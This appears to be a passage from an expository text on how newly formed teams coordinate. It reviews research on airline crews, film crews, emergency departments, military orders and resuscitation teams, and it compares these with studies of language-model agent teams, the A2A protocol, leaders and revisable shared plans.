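In *Who Takes the Lead?* (2026), a person and a language-model agent each control a character in a maze, and the team succeeds when either character reaches the target. On each turn, the agent either moves its own character or hands the move to the person. The researchers vary the starting positions to control which of the two has the shorter route.

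Of the four models tested, those that could reliably solve the maze alone gave the person the first move about 80 percent of the time when the person had the shorter route. When the person had no advantage, these models almost always took the first move themselves. Command R, which was much worse at solving the maze, did not adjust to who had the shorter route. Someone who only counted how often the agent involved the person might have thought a strong model was ignoring its partner when it was choosing the faster route.

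Sharing control is harder when neither partner can see everything. In *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation*, Natarajan, Xue and colleagues (2024) had people steer a simulated robot across a frozen lake with slippery patches. Both the person and the robot sometimes misjudged which squares were safe, and fog hid part of the lake from the person. The robot could carry out the person's move, block it, or make a different one.

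In two experiments, with 30 and 28 people, the way the robot intervened affected both the team's score and how much people liked working with it. The researchers' own version continually estimated how willing each person was to accept its interventions and used that estimate to decide when to step in. It raised the team's score, and people trusted it more and accepted more of its corrections. So a robot has to consider whether the person will accept a correction as well as whether the correction is right.

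## Can fixed roles and standard procedures replace shared history?

Airlines cannot give every pair of pilots a shared history, so they teach all their pilots the same set of roles and procedures. A first officer meeting a captain for the first time does not know whether the captain is patient, talkative or forgetful, but does know what any captain at that airline is supposed to do, in what order and in which words.

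The saving is enormous. An airline with 1,000 captains and 1,000 first officers has

1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000

possible pairs. A captain who flew with a different first officer every week would need 19 years to meet them all once. If the airline writes one procedure, 2,000 people have to learn it, and each of them is then ready for 1,000 partners. A new first officer takes one course instead of making 1,000 acquaintances.

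The procedure covers only what its writers foresaw, though, and two people can fill the same role in different ways. Each pair still has to work out for itself what the procedure doesn't cover.

### How two pilots divide a flight

Every airline crew has a captain, who is legally in command, and a first officer. Becker and Ayton (2024), in *Effects of Flight Crew Role Assignment on Aviation Accidents and Incidents*, describe two jobs that they divide between them. The pilot flying operates the controls, by hand or through the autopilot. The pilot monitoring watches the flight path, the aircraft's systems and the other pilot. The captain assigns these jobs, and by custom the two pilots swap after each flight, so every pilot learns both.

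An ordinary departure then goes roughly like this:

1. The captain says who will fly.
2. One pilot reads a checklist aloud, and the other checks each item and gives a set reply.
3. During takeoff, the pilot monitoring makes callouts, which are set words at set moments. "V1", for example, marks the speed beyond which it is too late to stop safely on the runway.
4. When air traffic control assigns a new altitude, one of the pilots repeats it (a read-back), and the controller listens for mistakes.
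5. A pilot who needs to take over says "I have control", so that two people don't steer at once.

Because pilots use set words at set moments, they can easily notice a missing callout or a wrong reply, even from a partner they have never flown with.

Nearly all airlines work this way, so there is no comparison group of crews without procedures. But researchers can test whether the system makes pilots interchangeable. If it did, it would not matter whether the captain or the first officer was flying.

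Which pilot is flying seems to matter a good deal. Becker and Ayton examined 841 accidents and incidents from 2000 to 2020 in which they could tell who was flying. The captain was flying in 597 of them (71 percent), and in 80 percent of the 204 that destroyed the aircraft or damaged it beyond repair. The NTSB had found a similar imbalance in its 37 older accidents. Since then, airlines have had to train crews in teamwork, and in 2003 US regulators renamed the "pilot not flying" the "pilot monitoring" to emphasize the duty to monitor. The captain's share of the events still rose between 2000 and 2020.

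The comparison assumes that captains fly about half of all flights. To check this, Becker and Ayton looked at 30 collisions with birds and other wildlife, which should be equally likely whichever pilot is flying. The captain was flying in 14 of them. A sample that small is compatible with any true share from about 28 to 66 percent, so it only just rules out captains flying 71 percent of all flights.

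It is harder to tell whether captains fly the more dangerous half of the flights. Rules require them to fly in some low-visibility conditions and at a few difficult airports, and they may decide to fly a leg themselves if a storm is forecast. Bird strikes can't show whether this happens, because they are no more likely on difficult landings. Becker and Ayton did account for handovers during the flight. Even when they counted every event in which the captain took over or joined in at the controls as the first officer's, the captain was still flying in 58 percent of events. They could not correct for swaps before departure.

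If the effect is real, there are two likely reasons. A captain who is both flying and commanding may have too much to do, and a junior pilot may hesitate to correct a senior one. A simulator experiment by Behrend and Dehais, which Becker and Ayton summarize, supports the second. Sixty-two commercial pilots faced a tailwind that, under company procedures, required them to abandon the landing, and only about half did. Rank made no significant difference among the pilots who were flying, but among those who were monitoring, captains called off the landing significantly more often than first officers. The monitoring pilots all had the same job and the same rule, but those with more authority evidently found the rule easier to apply.

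### Film crews and hospital pods

Film crews also form for one job and then break up. *Gaffers, Gofers, and Grips* (Bechky, 2006), a study of film sets, found that roles organize the day's work and provide continuity from one production to the next. Crew members teach each other what a role involves by thanking people enthusiastically, correcting them politely and joking about the roles. They build their careers by moving between productions, so how they behave on one set can affect whether they work on the next.

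A film role therefore leaves more unspecified than a pilot's procedure, and people settle the details on the set. *Stepping In and Out* (2021) followed two crews, one for a year and one for three months, and found that they coordinated partly through informal practices that seemed to go against the formal structure.

A hospital study provides better evidence on whether clear roles are enough. In *Team Scaffolds*, Valentine and Edmondson (2015) studied an American emergency department before and after it reorganized. At first, staff had well-defined roles but no fixed groups. The first free nurse picked up a new patient's chart from a counter, followed by the first free resident (a junior doctor) and then the first free attending (a senior doctor). A doctor with six patients might work with six different nurses, who could be anywhere in the department.

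The hospital then divided the department into four pods, each with its own beds and computers. A pod usually had three nurses, one or two residents and one attending. They shared responsibility for all the pod's patients. New patients went to each pod in turn.

The people in a pod were still near-strangers. Managers assigned them more or less at random for each shift, and a pod's entire staff could be replaced within five hours. Valentine and Edmondson sometimes saw people introduce themselves to each other after an hour of working together. On one day after the change, 38 nurses, 23 residents and 15 attendings worked in the department. Leaving shift times aside, there were about 32 million possible pods of three nurses, two residents and one attending, so nobody could have relied on knowing the group.

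| Average | Before pods | With pods |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's time in the department | 8.3 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Colleagues each person shared patients with in a day | 17.1 | 12.8 |
| Patients shared with each of those colleagues | 2.7 | 3.1 |

After adjusting for earlier trends and other changes, Valentine and Edmondson also estimated the improvement at about three hours, or nearly 40 percent. Deaths in the department did not change significantly.

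The roles were the same before and after, so clear roles alone had not prevented a lot of delay. Valentine and Edmondson call the addition a team scaffold, meaning a small, clearly bounded set of roles with joint responsibility for a whole task, which different people can fill from shift to shift. A nurse recalled having to cross the department "all timid" to find a doctor, but in a pod, nurses could see which doctor was theirs and felt entitled to ask for an answer. Read-backs also became routine, with a colleague repeating a doctor's spoken order and the doctor confirming it.

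However, the three hours are the combined effect of several changes. The hospital also standardized nursing assessments, laboratory work and discharge paperwork, added computer alerts for patients who had waited too long, and seated doctors and nurses together. Some of these changes are standard procedures, so they support the broader case for structure, but nobody can say how much each change contributed. Extra staff do not explain the improvement, since the number of patients per staff member rose from 3.3 to 4.0 a day.

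City Hospital was also doing so badly beforehand that a national group of hospitals considered it an outlier. Departments doing unusually badly tend to improve anyway, and there was no comparison hospital. Valentine and Edmondson note that similar teams in manufacturing have had mixed results, perhaps because nurses and doctors divide their work more clearly than engineers do. The pods also competed to clear their patients fastest, and staff became less willing to help in another pod.

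### Orders for situations nobody planned

Armies drill soldiers in roles and procedures for situations they expect, such as coming under fire, until each member of a squad knows what to do without discussion. For unexpected situations, a commander's orders include a statement of intent, which gives the purpose of the operation and the result the commander wants. Suppose a company is ordered to hold a bridge, with the stated purpose of keeping the enemy from crossing the river. If the company finds the bridge destroyed, it can guard the nearest ford without asking.

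The US Army added commander's intent to its doctrine in 1982, borrowing from a German tradition that depended on superiors knowing their subordinates personally. A question close to this section's is whether a written statement of intent can work as well without that knowledge.

An exercise with four active-duty US Army battalions tested how well statements of intent worked. Each battalion commander received a realistic order from above and wrote an order, including a statement of intent, for four company commanders. The company commanders had a week to make their own plans. An investigator then described two surprises to them. In one, a company could not carry out its task but could still serve the battalion's larger aim. In the other, it had finished easily and had to decide what to do next. The company commanders said what they would do, and the battalion commanders, who had already said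 what they expected, judged the answers.

That produced 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 decisions. The battalion commanders accepted 17 of them (53 percent) as matching their intent. But three of the 17 matched only by luck, because the company commander had misread the situation. Another three differed substantially from what the battalion commander had wanted, but he accepted them because the thinking behind them was broadly right. Without those six, the total falls to 11 of 32, or 34 percent.

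Company commanders who had served longer under their battalion commanders showed no clear advantage. Their time together ranged from one week to 21 months, but with only 16 company commanders, the exercise could easily have missed a moderate advantage. The successful company commanders referred to the written intent and said they would coordinate with neighboring units before acting. The unsuccessful ones generally did not mention the intent. Some pairs also disagreed about the meaning of standard terms such as "delay", a kind of disagreement that common procedures are supposed to prevent.

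These figures show that stating a purpose often fails to produce the decision a commander wants. We can't tell from them whether it still helps, because every battalion had a statement of intent and nobody measured how the company commanders would have done without one.

### Giving a role to a language model

Roles and procedures clearly help people who don't know each other, although they work better when the group is defined and don't remove differences in rank. Applying the transfer test also means checking whether their preconditions can hold for AI agents. Somebody has to assign the roles, everyone has to know what each one involves, and those who fill them have to behave accordingly.

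Developers can easily assign a role to a language model, usually with a role prompt, which is an instruction at the start of the work such as "You are the reviewer." They can also give all the agents in a system the same written procedure, which a model reads in seconds, while a pilot needs weeks of training.

Making sure everyone understands the role the same way is harder. A reviewer might correct mistakes or only report them, and a partner built by another company may never have seen the prompt that defines the role. The largest group of failures in Cemri and colleagues' collection involved how developers had specified the task or the roles.

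Giving an agent a role also doesn't guarantee that it will follow it. Airlines test their pilots on procedures every year, whereas a role prompt is only text, and models differ in how reliably they follow it. Khatua and colleagues' coding agents sometimes broke explicit promises to their partners. The later CooperBench team with a leader did somewhat better than the pair without one, but the team with a leader also had a shared task list and notepad, so the effect of the roles alone is unknown.

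### What an agent card settles

Agents from different companies need a way to find out what the others do. The most prominent attempt at a standard is the Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, which Google published in April 2025. Its first stable version, 1.0, came out in March 2026, according to the developer guide *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026).

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* has each agent publish an agent card, a file that gives its identity, skills, address and how to log in. Another agent reads the card and sends it a task. Neither agent has to share its plans, memory or tools with the other. This is fairly pure role-based coordination, since each agent has only a description of its partner's job.

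The protocol settles some matters completely and others not at all.

| Question | Answer under A2A 1.0 |
|---|---|
| Where is an agent's card? | At a fixed path on its owner's website |
| How does another agent send it work? | In a message of text, files or structured data |
| Is the work finished? | Yes, if the task's status is completed, failed, canceled or rejected |
| Does the agent need something before it can continue? | Yes, if the status is "input required" or "authorization required" |
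| Which of several agents suits a task? | Open: there is no standard registry to search |
| What exactly does a skill include? | Open: a skill is a name with tags and examples |
| Does the agent do the job well? | Open |

The status updates, like a pilot's callouts, are fixed words that mean the same thing whoever sends them. The card, however, describes the job in ordinary language. Google Cloud's documentation, for example, describes a "Recipe Agent" as an "Agent that helps users with recipes and cooking." Two agents could publish that same card even if only one of them asks about allergies before suggesting a dish. Matching a task to an agent therefore still takes a model's judgment or a list the developer has written by hand, as Ghumare points out in the guide's second part.

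A message can also follow the format and still be misunderstood. A2A would not have helped the two Grok-3 agents that read maze coordinates in opposite orders, because the numbers would have arrived correctly but each agent would still have taken them to mean a different square. The protocol could carry an explanation of the order, but one of the agents would first have to realize that the other needed it. An airline's procedures also specify what the words mean and what each pilot does next.

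Owners can sign their agents' cards so that others can detect tampering, but those others must still decide whether to trust the signer. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that more than 150 organizations support the A2A protocol. This wide support makes a common format more useful to everyone who adopts it, but it doesn't measure how well unfamiliar agents work together.

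### Agreeing without negotiation

When a procedure doesn't cover a situation, agents may still make matching choices if they reason about it in the same way. Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, tested this with simulated robots. On each of 100 maps, two to six robots had to reach an equal number of goals, one robot per goal. A language model ranked the goals for each robot, and the robots exchanged these rankings once. When several robots wanted the same goal, each one's model separately named the robot that should have it. If the models disagreed, the robots waited a step and tried once more. If they still disagreed, the computer chose at random.

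In one example, robot 1 is 3 steps from goal G and 5 from goal H, and robot 2 is 4 steps from G and 8 from H. Both prefer G. If robot 1 takes G, robot 2 needs 8 steps to reach H, so the team finishes in 8. If robot 2 takes G, robot 1 reaches H in 5 steps and the team finishes in 5. Both robots should therefore choose robot 2 for G, although robot 1 is closer.

Sinishaw and colleagues compared the models' choices with a fixed rule that always gives the goal to the lowest-numbered robot. The table shows how often each model's agents agreed on the first attempt and how many steps the team needed on average, excluding the few failed runs. The best possible assignment took 13.17 steps.

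| Model | Agreed at first attempt | Steps with fixed rule | Steps with models' choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 99.0% | 14.06 | 13.78 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 96.6% | 14.37 | 13.74 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 95.9% | 18.13 | 15.37 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 90.9% | 16.21 | 14.77 |
| Phi-4 14B | 90.2% | 15.26 | 14.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70.7% | 18.16 | 17.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.6% | 18.26 | 17.36 |

All seven are small models that people can download and run themselves. Two agents choosing at random would agree half the time, so the weakest model was not far above chance. Even so, teams were faster on average with every model's choices than with the fixed rule.

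The agents that agreed were all copies of one model, and their instructions told them so. Sinishaw and colleagues also used a setting that makes a model give nearly the same answer each time it sees the same question. The 99.0 percent therefore measures how consistent Gemma is with itself. The study did not pair different models, though the result might carry over to them to some extent. The two Gemma models' choices nearly always matched and were the best available, so another model that also found the best choice would agree with them even if it shared none of their habits. This would not help where several choices are equally good, as with the two sides of a corridor.

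Agents that follow the fixed rule agree every time, whoever built them, an advantage the table does not show. The rule ignores distance, but a better one could give the goal to whichever robot lets the team finish soonest and break ties by the lowest robot number. Every robot already has the distances it needs to apply this rule. In the example above, it picks robot 2, and no model has to predict another's answer. Judgment would still be necessary for conflicts that nobody could describe in advance, but in this task a well-written procedure could probably have provided most of the benefit.

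The last part of the transfer test is whether the mechanism has helped AI agents with unfamiliar partners, and the best evidence comes from Hanabi. In Chirra and colleagues' experiment, giving the models written conventions greatly improved their programs' scores with the bot that hints as human players do. The instructions replaced much of what the models would have had to learn by playing with the bot. But the bot always follows its conventions exactly, so it is a more dependable partner than a first officer who hesitates to correct a captain, or an agent that promises to add a check and doesn't.

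## What should happen in a new team's first minutes?

Members of a new team should use their first minutes to settle who will do what and to get into the habit of answering each other. Observations of flight crews and emergency teams support this, and in one randomized trial, ten minutes of leadership instruction still improved students' resuscitation four months later. Language-model agents also do much better when they can talk to each other, but appointing one as leader has not consistently helped.

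### Why early habits last

An airline captain normally briefs the crew before their first flight together. According to Zijlstra and colleagues, Ginnett studied airline crews in the 1980s and found that a captain's behavior in those first moments set the tone for that flight and any later ones. They also describe a team that Gersick followed through a 12-week project. Exchanges of less than a minute at the very start began habits that lasted for half the project and slowed its progress.

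Habits last partly because they save effort. Once two pilots have a routine of question and answer, neither has to work out who should speak next. People also learn what to expect from the first few exchanges. A first officer who gets a considered reply to an early suggestion will probably make another, but may not if the suggestion is met with silence.

But people also bring habits from earlier teams. A captain who briefs well may also fly well and listen well, so a good start may reflect the captain's skill rather than cause the good flight. Ginnett's and Gersick's observations can't separate these explanations.

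A single famous case can't settle the question either. In 1989 an engine exploded on United Airlines Flight 232, and more than half of the people aboard survived the crash landing. In *How Swift Starting Action Teams Get off the Ground*, McKinney, Barker and colleagues (2005) give part of the credit to the crew's ability to communicate in a crisis. They draw on the case, other research on crews and their own flying experience to explain how highly trained strangers from one organization can perform well immediately. They present their explanation as a set of propositions for others to test.

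### Eighteen crews before takeoff

Zijlstra and colleagues did test some predictions about early talk, with the 18 new crews mentioned earlier. Each crew had two licensed pilots from a university course who had never flown as part of a crew. The researchers filmed them in a simulator from their arrival until they were cleared for takeoff, an average of 17 minutes. An instructor rated each flight. Seven crews met or exceeded the normal standard, and 11 fell short.

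Two observers divided the film into ten-second intervals and noted which of ten kinds of remark each pilot made, such as commands, suggestions, questions, answers and jokes. A computer program then searched for patterns, meaning sequences of remarks, such as a question followed by an answer, that occurred at least three times and more often than chance would explain. Small patterns could combine into larger ones.

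The researchers had made five predictions about the more effective crews, and three held.

| Prediction | Less effective crews | More effective crews | *p* (one-tailed) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More patterned talk | 40.3 occurrences | 24.1 occurrences | 0.118 | Failed |
| Fewer different patterns | 8.5 | 4.3 | 0.056 | Failed |
| Steadier pattern length (lower is steadier) | 0.39 | −0.01 | 0.019 | Held |
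| Steadier pattern complexity (lower is steadier) | 0.37 | −0.01 | 0.018 | Held |
| Fewer patterns involving only one pilot | 1.9 | 0.4 | 0.012 | Held |

The effective crews differed from the others in how their remarks fitted together, most visibly in whether anyone replied. They did not make significantly more remarks of any kind. One-sided patterns occurred 75 times in the less effective crews and 11 times in the effective ones. Of the 75, 58 came from the pilot who was not at the controls, who typically asked a question or made a remark, waited, and then answered it alone. The researchers had suspected that domineering pilots at the controls were responsible.

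The pilot's silence may have made the crew more likely to miss things, or it may have been a symptom of a weak crew, if the pilot was silent because of a struggle to get the aircraft ready. A single crew also accounted for 25 of the 75 occurrences.

The statistics are also fragile. The three successful predictions only just passed the researchers' threshold of 0.02, which allows about a 10 percent chance of at least one false positive across the five predictions. With the more usual 5 percent, the threshold would have been 0.01 and none would have passed. Steadier length and steadier complexity may also be nearly the same result, because crews with longer patterns generally had more complex ones.

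The ratings are also a problem. Each crew had only one rater, an instructor who had listened to the preflight talk and used a checklist that gives credit for clearly communicating who does what. So the study partly shows that crews who communicated well got good marks for communication.

### When repetition goes with worse results

An experiment with first-aid groups seems at first to contradict the finding about steady patterns. In *Comparing aggregated and nonlinear measures of coordinative behaviors*, Brodin, Fernlund and colleagues (2026) sent groups of three strangers into a staged car accident with two victims, an actor with a heavily bleeding arm and a mannequin in cardiac arrest. To keep the groups ad hoc, the researchers seated people behind screens, gave them hearing protection, and did not tell them that they would have partners.

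Three experts rated the first aid. Among the 14 groups in the analysis, those with more repetitive coordination did worse: a group one standard deviation above average in repetition scored 0.57 standard deviations lower. The total time that groups spent coordinating made no significant difference. (The article's conclusion says at one point that repetition went with better first aid, but its results table shows the opposite.)

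The two studies' apparently conflicting results may both reflect one person repeating themselves without getting a response. Brodin and colleagues counted a repetition only when the same person did the same kind of coordinating again. Zijlstra and colleagues' less effective pilots had more patterns with only one speaker. They also had more repeated patterns overall, although that difference could be chance.

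The tasks also differ. Two pilots must consult each other to prepare an airliner properly, but three bystanders with two victims can do a lot of good without conferring. The first-aid result may also be weaker than it appears, because the researchers dropped two groups that had too little repetition to analyze, and both had given below-average first aid.

### Ten minutes on how to lead

The Basel resuscitation trial left open whether a shortage of directions slows a new team down or merely accompanies a slow start. A later trial from the same research program goes a long way toward answering that. Hunziker, Tschan and colleagues (2010), in *Human factors in resuscitation*, describe how 237 medical students first took part in a simulated cardiac arrest and then received ten minutes of extra instruction, chosen at random. Half learned about technique. The others learned to do four things:

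- decide what to do;
- tell colleagues what they should do;
- make short, clear statements;
- make sure that the team follows the standard resuscitation steps.

Four months later, the students who had learned about leadership started resuscitation sooner, had more hands-on time and gave chest compressions at a better rate. Both halves had received extra teaching, so extra attention from an instructor does not explain the difference. The patients were mannequins and the doctors were students, but this is much stronger evidence than a correlation between leadership and success.

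Leading is also work in itself. The same review describes a study of 20 real resuscitations in which leaders who took part in the physical treatment tended to lead less well, and their teams tended to perform worse. A team with enough people can therefore benefit from a leader who leaves the hands-on work to others, though a crew of two pilots is too small for this.

### Orders that come back

Closed-loop communication works like a pilot's read-back: a nurse repeats the drug and dose that a doctor has ordered, and the doctor confirms them.

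*Team leader communication in ad hoc teams* (Aaberg, Johannesen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed eight studies of how leaders of emergency teams communicate, all of them observational. The most striking result comes from 89 real cases in a children's trauma center. At any given moment, an outstanding order was 3.6 times as likely to be completed if the team had closed the loop. The benefit was clear for drugs, intravenous lines and laboratory tests, but not for intravenous fluids.

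Some of that difference may come from who received the order. A nurse who is free can answer and start work at once, while a busy one may do neither. A randomized trial could show how much of the difference this explains.

Announcing something to the whole room is less reliable. In 46 other pediatric emergencies, leaders called out a summary in 63 percent of cases, but only 6 percent of these call-outs drew a response. Teamwork ratings were slightly higher when leaders called out a summary (42.3 points against 40.0), but the effect disappeared after the researchers accounted for some leaders appearing in several cases.

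Good communication seems to speed up care, but it is less clear whether it saves lives. Across 441 trauma patients at 19 hospitals, teams rated higher for leadership and communication moved patients to the next phase of care sooner. The ratings had no significant link to deaths in the hospital.

A closed loop also confirms only that a message has arrived. Hunziker and colleagues describe a simulation in which 20 teams of doctors treated a mannequin with a severe allergic reaction. Its complaints misleadingly suggested air trapped around a lung. In half the teams, a doctor reported uneven breath sounds, although the sounds were the same on both sides. No colleague corrected the mistake, even when several had listened to the chest. Only 6 teams reached the right diagnosis unaided, compared with 17 of 20 when the complaints were not misleading. Teams whose members thought aloud and connected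 facts did better than those that simply announced a diagnosis.

### Arriving after the start

People who join an emergency late have to catch up without slowing everyone down. Hunziker and colleagues describe 20 simulated cardiac arrests in which three nurses began treatment, then a junior doctor joined them, then a senior doctor. Until the first doctor arrived, teams did better if the first nurse on the scene led clearly.

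In all 20 teams, the nurses handed over leadership as soon as the junior doctor came in, but not every junior doctor took over. Teams performed better when the junior doctor led more in their first 30 seconds, but leading more after that made no difference. If the newcomer doesn't take over, the team has no leader, probably at a moment when everyone is waiting for instructions.

The senior doctors helped most by asking questions that drew the junior doctors' attention to possible problems, and less by taking over. The comparison is not quite fair, since senior doctors are more likely to take over when things are already going badly.

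Of 201 pieces of information that these kinds of teams gave to newcomers, 18 percent were inaccurate. Teams had the most trouble with numbers that changed during treatment, such as how many shocks or how much of a drug the patient had received. They made fewer of these mistakes when someone had announced the running total at the time, for example by saying "this is the third shock."

A late arrival should therefore ask what the problem is and what the team has already tried, and check any counts or doses against a record or a monitor. They should also say who they are and what they are about to do. Whether they should take over depends on their role. If the team expects them to lead, they should start leading within half a minute or say plainly that someone else will. If a capable person is already leading, asking about something that person may have missed usually helps more than giving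 new orders.

*Leveraging Large Language Model for Heterogeneous Ad Hoc Teamwork Collaboration* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar routine for a robot that joins other robots partway through tidying a house. On arrival, the robot broadcasts its position, how much it can lift and how long its battery will last, and its teammates reply with the same facts about themselves. Before each new task, it announces its plan. If the replies show that the plan won't work, it tries its next choice.

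### Plans that agents can change

Language-model agents can easily brief each other, follow a leader and repeat messages back, so they could copy these practices. But each practice uses tokens, the small units of text that developers pay for when a model reads or writes.

Agent teams do better when they can talk. In *AgentWorld*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave teams of 3 to 20 agents tasks in an online role-playing game, where, for example, miners, smiths and woodworkers had to supply each other. Teams based on Gemini 3 Flash completed 52 percent of tasks when they could chat and 23 percent when they could not. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), removing communication hurt coordination more than removing the agents' notes or their reasoning.

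More talk is not always better, though. GPT-5 Mini sent four times as many messages as Gemini in the role-playing game but completed only 36 percent of the tasks. DeepSeek R1-70B completed the fewest, 20 percent. It sent its first message in about the fifth round, while the other models began in the first or second, but it may simply be a weaker model. When Shu and colleagues sorted Gemini's communication errors, the largest group, at 38 percent, was stale or redundant messages, such as requests for materials after a teammate had already finished the job. Like the newcomers in the resuscitation studies, the agents had trouble keeping up with facts that changed.

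Briefing agents did not help when they could not talk afterward. Shu and colleagues gave silent agents a shared plan written by people, and the success rate was 18 percent, compared with 23 percent without the plan. These percentages look like 6 tasks out of 34 and 8 out of 35, so the plan probably did no real harm. The researchers reasonably attribute the lack of benefit to the silence, since silent agents can neither tell whether their teammates are on schedule nor repair the plan when it breaks.

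*Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026) gives better evidence that plans should be open to revision. In its method, LATTE, agents share a chart of the remaining tasks and revise it as they work. The costs below are on a relative scale, so only the comparison between rows matters.

| Kind of team | Accuracy | Token cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared plan that agents revise (LATTE) | 79.7% | 47.5 | 66.7 |
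| No leader | 73.9% | 120.9 | 69.3 |
| Leader and workers | 70.1% | 104.2 | 105.7 |
| Shared plan that stays fixed | 57.6% | 86.9 | 110.7 |
| Fixed sequence of roles (MetaGPT) | 33.9% | 228.7 | 289.0 |

Agents with a revisable plan were far more accurate than those with a fixed plan, and used just over half as many tokens. They were also more accurate than teams with no leader, though that difference could be chance (*p* = 0.16), and used only about 40 percent as many tokens as those teams. A new team of agents should therefore start with a plan, as long as the team can revise it.

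### Do agents need a leader?

The cleanest test so far of a leader's authority came out against it. In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026) had teams of five agents (a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager) write reports on 43 laptops. Two teams covered each laptop, one with a manager who could send work back for revision up to twice and the other with a manager who could only comment.

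Teams with the more powerful manager used 51.5 percent more tokens, but their reports scored slightly lower for usefulness, averaging 4.62 on a five-point scale compared with 4.72 for the flat teams. Their first drafts were about as good as the flat teams' reports, but revision filled them with words like "may" and "could". The difference in scores is tiny, and the judges were the same five AI models that had filled the roles.

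Each team's models came from a pool built by five companies, so this experiment comes closer than most to testing unfamiliar partners. But its manager mostly reviewed what others had finished, while the students in the leadership trial learned to divide up the work at the start of a cardiac arrest.

Other comparisons have not favored leaders either. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2025), in *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?*, found that flat teams of small models answered questions more accurately than teams with a leader, by about 5 percentage points on average. The flat teams voted, whereas a leader could overrule everyone else, so the difference may be due more to voting than to the absence of a leader. In the coding experiments of *When Agents Coordinate* (2026), four-agent teams with a coordinator succeeded in 8 out of 10 runs and flat teams in 5 out of 10.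 A second batch of runs brought the flat teams' total to 12 out of 20, and the gap could easily have been luck. In a more secure repeat with eight agents, the two kinds of team did equally well.

A leader can save tokens by ending a discussion early. In *Leadership as Coordination Control* (2026), the leadership style that stopped soonest used the fewest tokens, while flat teams were among those that used the most. A leader may also help by knowing more than the others. When Shu and colleagues let one agent read every message and coordinate the team, the success rate rose to 60 percent, with fewer messages. That is about two more tasks out of 35 than ordinary teams completed on what appears to be the same set of tasks, so the experiment needs repeating.

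*Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a manager agent that would break a goal into tasks, assign them to people and AI agents it has not worked with before, and revise the plan as work proceeds. This is still a research goal. In 20 simulated projects, managers based on GPT-5 could reach the goal, respect the constraints or finish quickly, but not reliably all three at once. Newer models may do better. Agachan and colleagues also cite an experiment in which an AI manager improved the performance of human teams just by communicating with them, so an AI may be more useful managing people than managing other agents.

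### Checking the answer as well as the message

A nurse who repeats an order may reveal that they misheard it. Agents that exchange text do not mishear, so simply repeating a message should help them less, but they still misunderstand messages and accept wrong answers from each other.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, tested habits that deal with this. As in the maze test, two agents each had half of the information needed to solve a puzzle. The researchers then told the agents to make only claims they could trace to the information given, ask their partner for specific missing facts, combine both halves before deciding, and work the answer out again before accepting it. Together, these instructions recovered about 38 percent (plus or minus 14 percentage points) of what the pairs had lost by collaborating.

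The researchers also removed one instruction at a time. The recovery fell to 10 percent without the instruction to rework the answer and to 18 percent without the one to ask questions. Dropping the instruction to combine both halves made almost no difference. The estimates are rough, but they suggest that an agent should independently check its partner's conclusions instead of just acknowledging them. The instructions are short, but the questions and recalculations they call for make conversations longer, so they are most worthwhile where a mistake would be serious.

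These pairs were copies of one model rather than strangers, but Sun and colleagues also paired different models to see how much performance they lost by collaborating. The results complicate the earlier finding from the maze that a stronger model should speak first. When GPT-5 worked with the much weaker GPT-4.1-nano, the pair scored 0.71 if GPT-5 opened the conversation and 0.76 if GPT-4.1-nano did. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in place of GPT-5, the order made no difference.

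## How do new teammates learn to predict each other?

Tennis doubles partners have no time to discuss who should take a ball hit between them, so each has to predict what the other will do. Psychologists usually explain this kind of coordination by the knowledge teammates share about the task and each other. Teams that share more of this knowledge tend to perform better, and naval teams improved after training to anticipate each other's needs. But a long history together may matter less than this explanation suggests, because regular doubles partners predicted each other only about as well as strangers probably would have. AI agents can identify some partners after about 20 moves, though the partners in tests so far have mostly matched ones on a list that researchers prepared in advance.

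### Knowledge that teammates share

Researchers developed the idea of a shared mental model after noticing how often expert teams coordinate without speaking. In doubles tennis, partners share knowledge about the task, such as where a ball will land, and about the team, such as which partner has the stronger return. They can know different things as long as they expect the same thing at the same moment.

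In *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* (2000), Mathieu and colleagues had 56 pairs of students fly missions in a computer flight-combat game. Each student separately judged how closely parts of the job were related, and a program compared the two partners' answers. Pairs with more similar answers later worked together and performed better. Better teamwork accounted for the whole link between similar answers and performance, so thinking alike seems to help only if it changes how partners work together.

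*The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) combined 65 studies of how knowledge is organized within teams. The organization of knowledge had a correlation of 0.38 with team performance, or 0.31 when researchers used objective measures such as a simulation score. If both quantities follow bell curves, a team with better-than-average shared knowledge has about a 60 percent chance of performing better than average at the lower correlation. A team's cohesion and teamwork together explained 11.6 percent of the variation in performance, and adding knowledge raised this to 18.4 percent.

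Thinking alike was not the most useful kind of knowledge. Knowing who knows what had a stronger link with both teamwork and performance.

| Kind of knowledge | Correlation with teamwork | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|
| Members have similar or accurate knowledge | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Members know who knows what | 0.62 | 0.44 |

This is encouraging for new teams, because people can find out who knows what by introducing themselves. But the 0.62 is probably too high, because some of the studies measured "who knows what" with questionnaires that also asked how well the team coordinated. Those studies were partly comparing teamwork with itself.

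It is also uncertain whether thinking alike makes people work well together, since people who work well together come to think alike. Agreement can do harm if everyone is wrong in the same way. If two partners both expect a short serve, both will be standing in the wrong place for a long one. Lim and Klein (2006) noted that few studies had examined whether shared knowledge also has to be accurate.

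### Who takes the ball?

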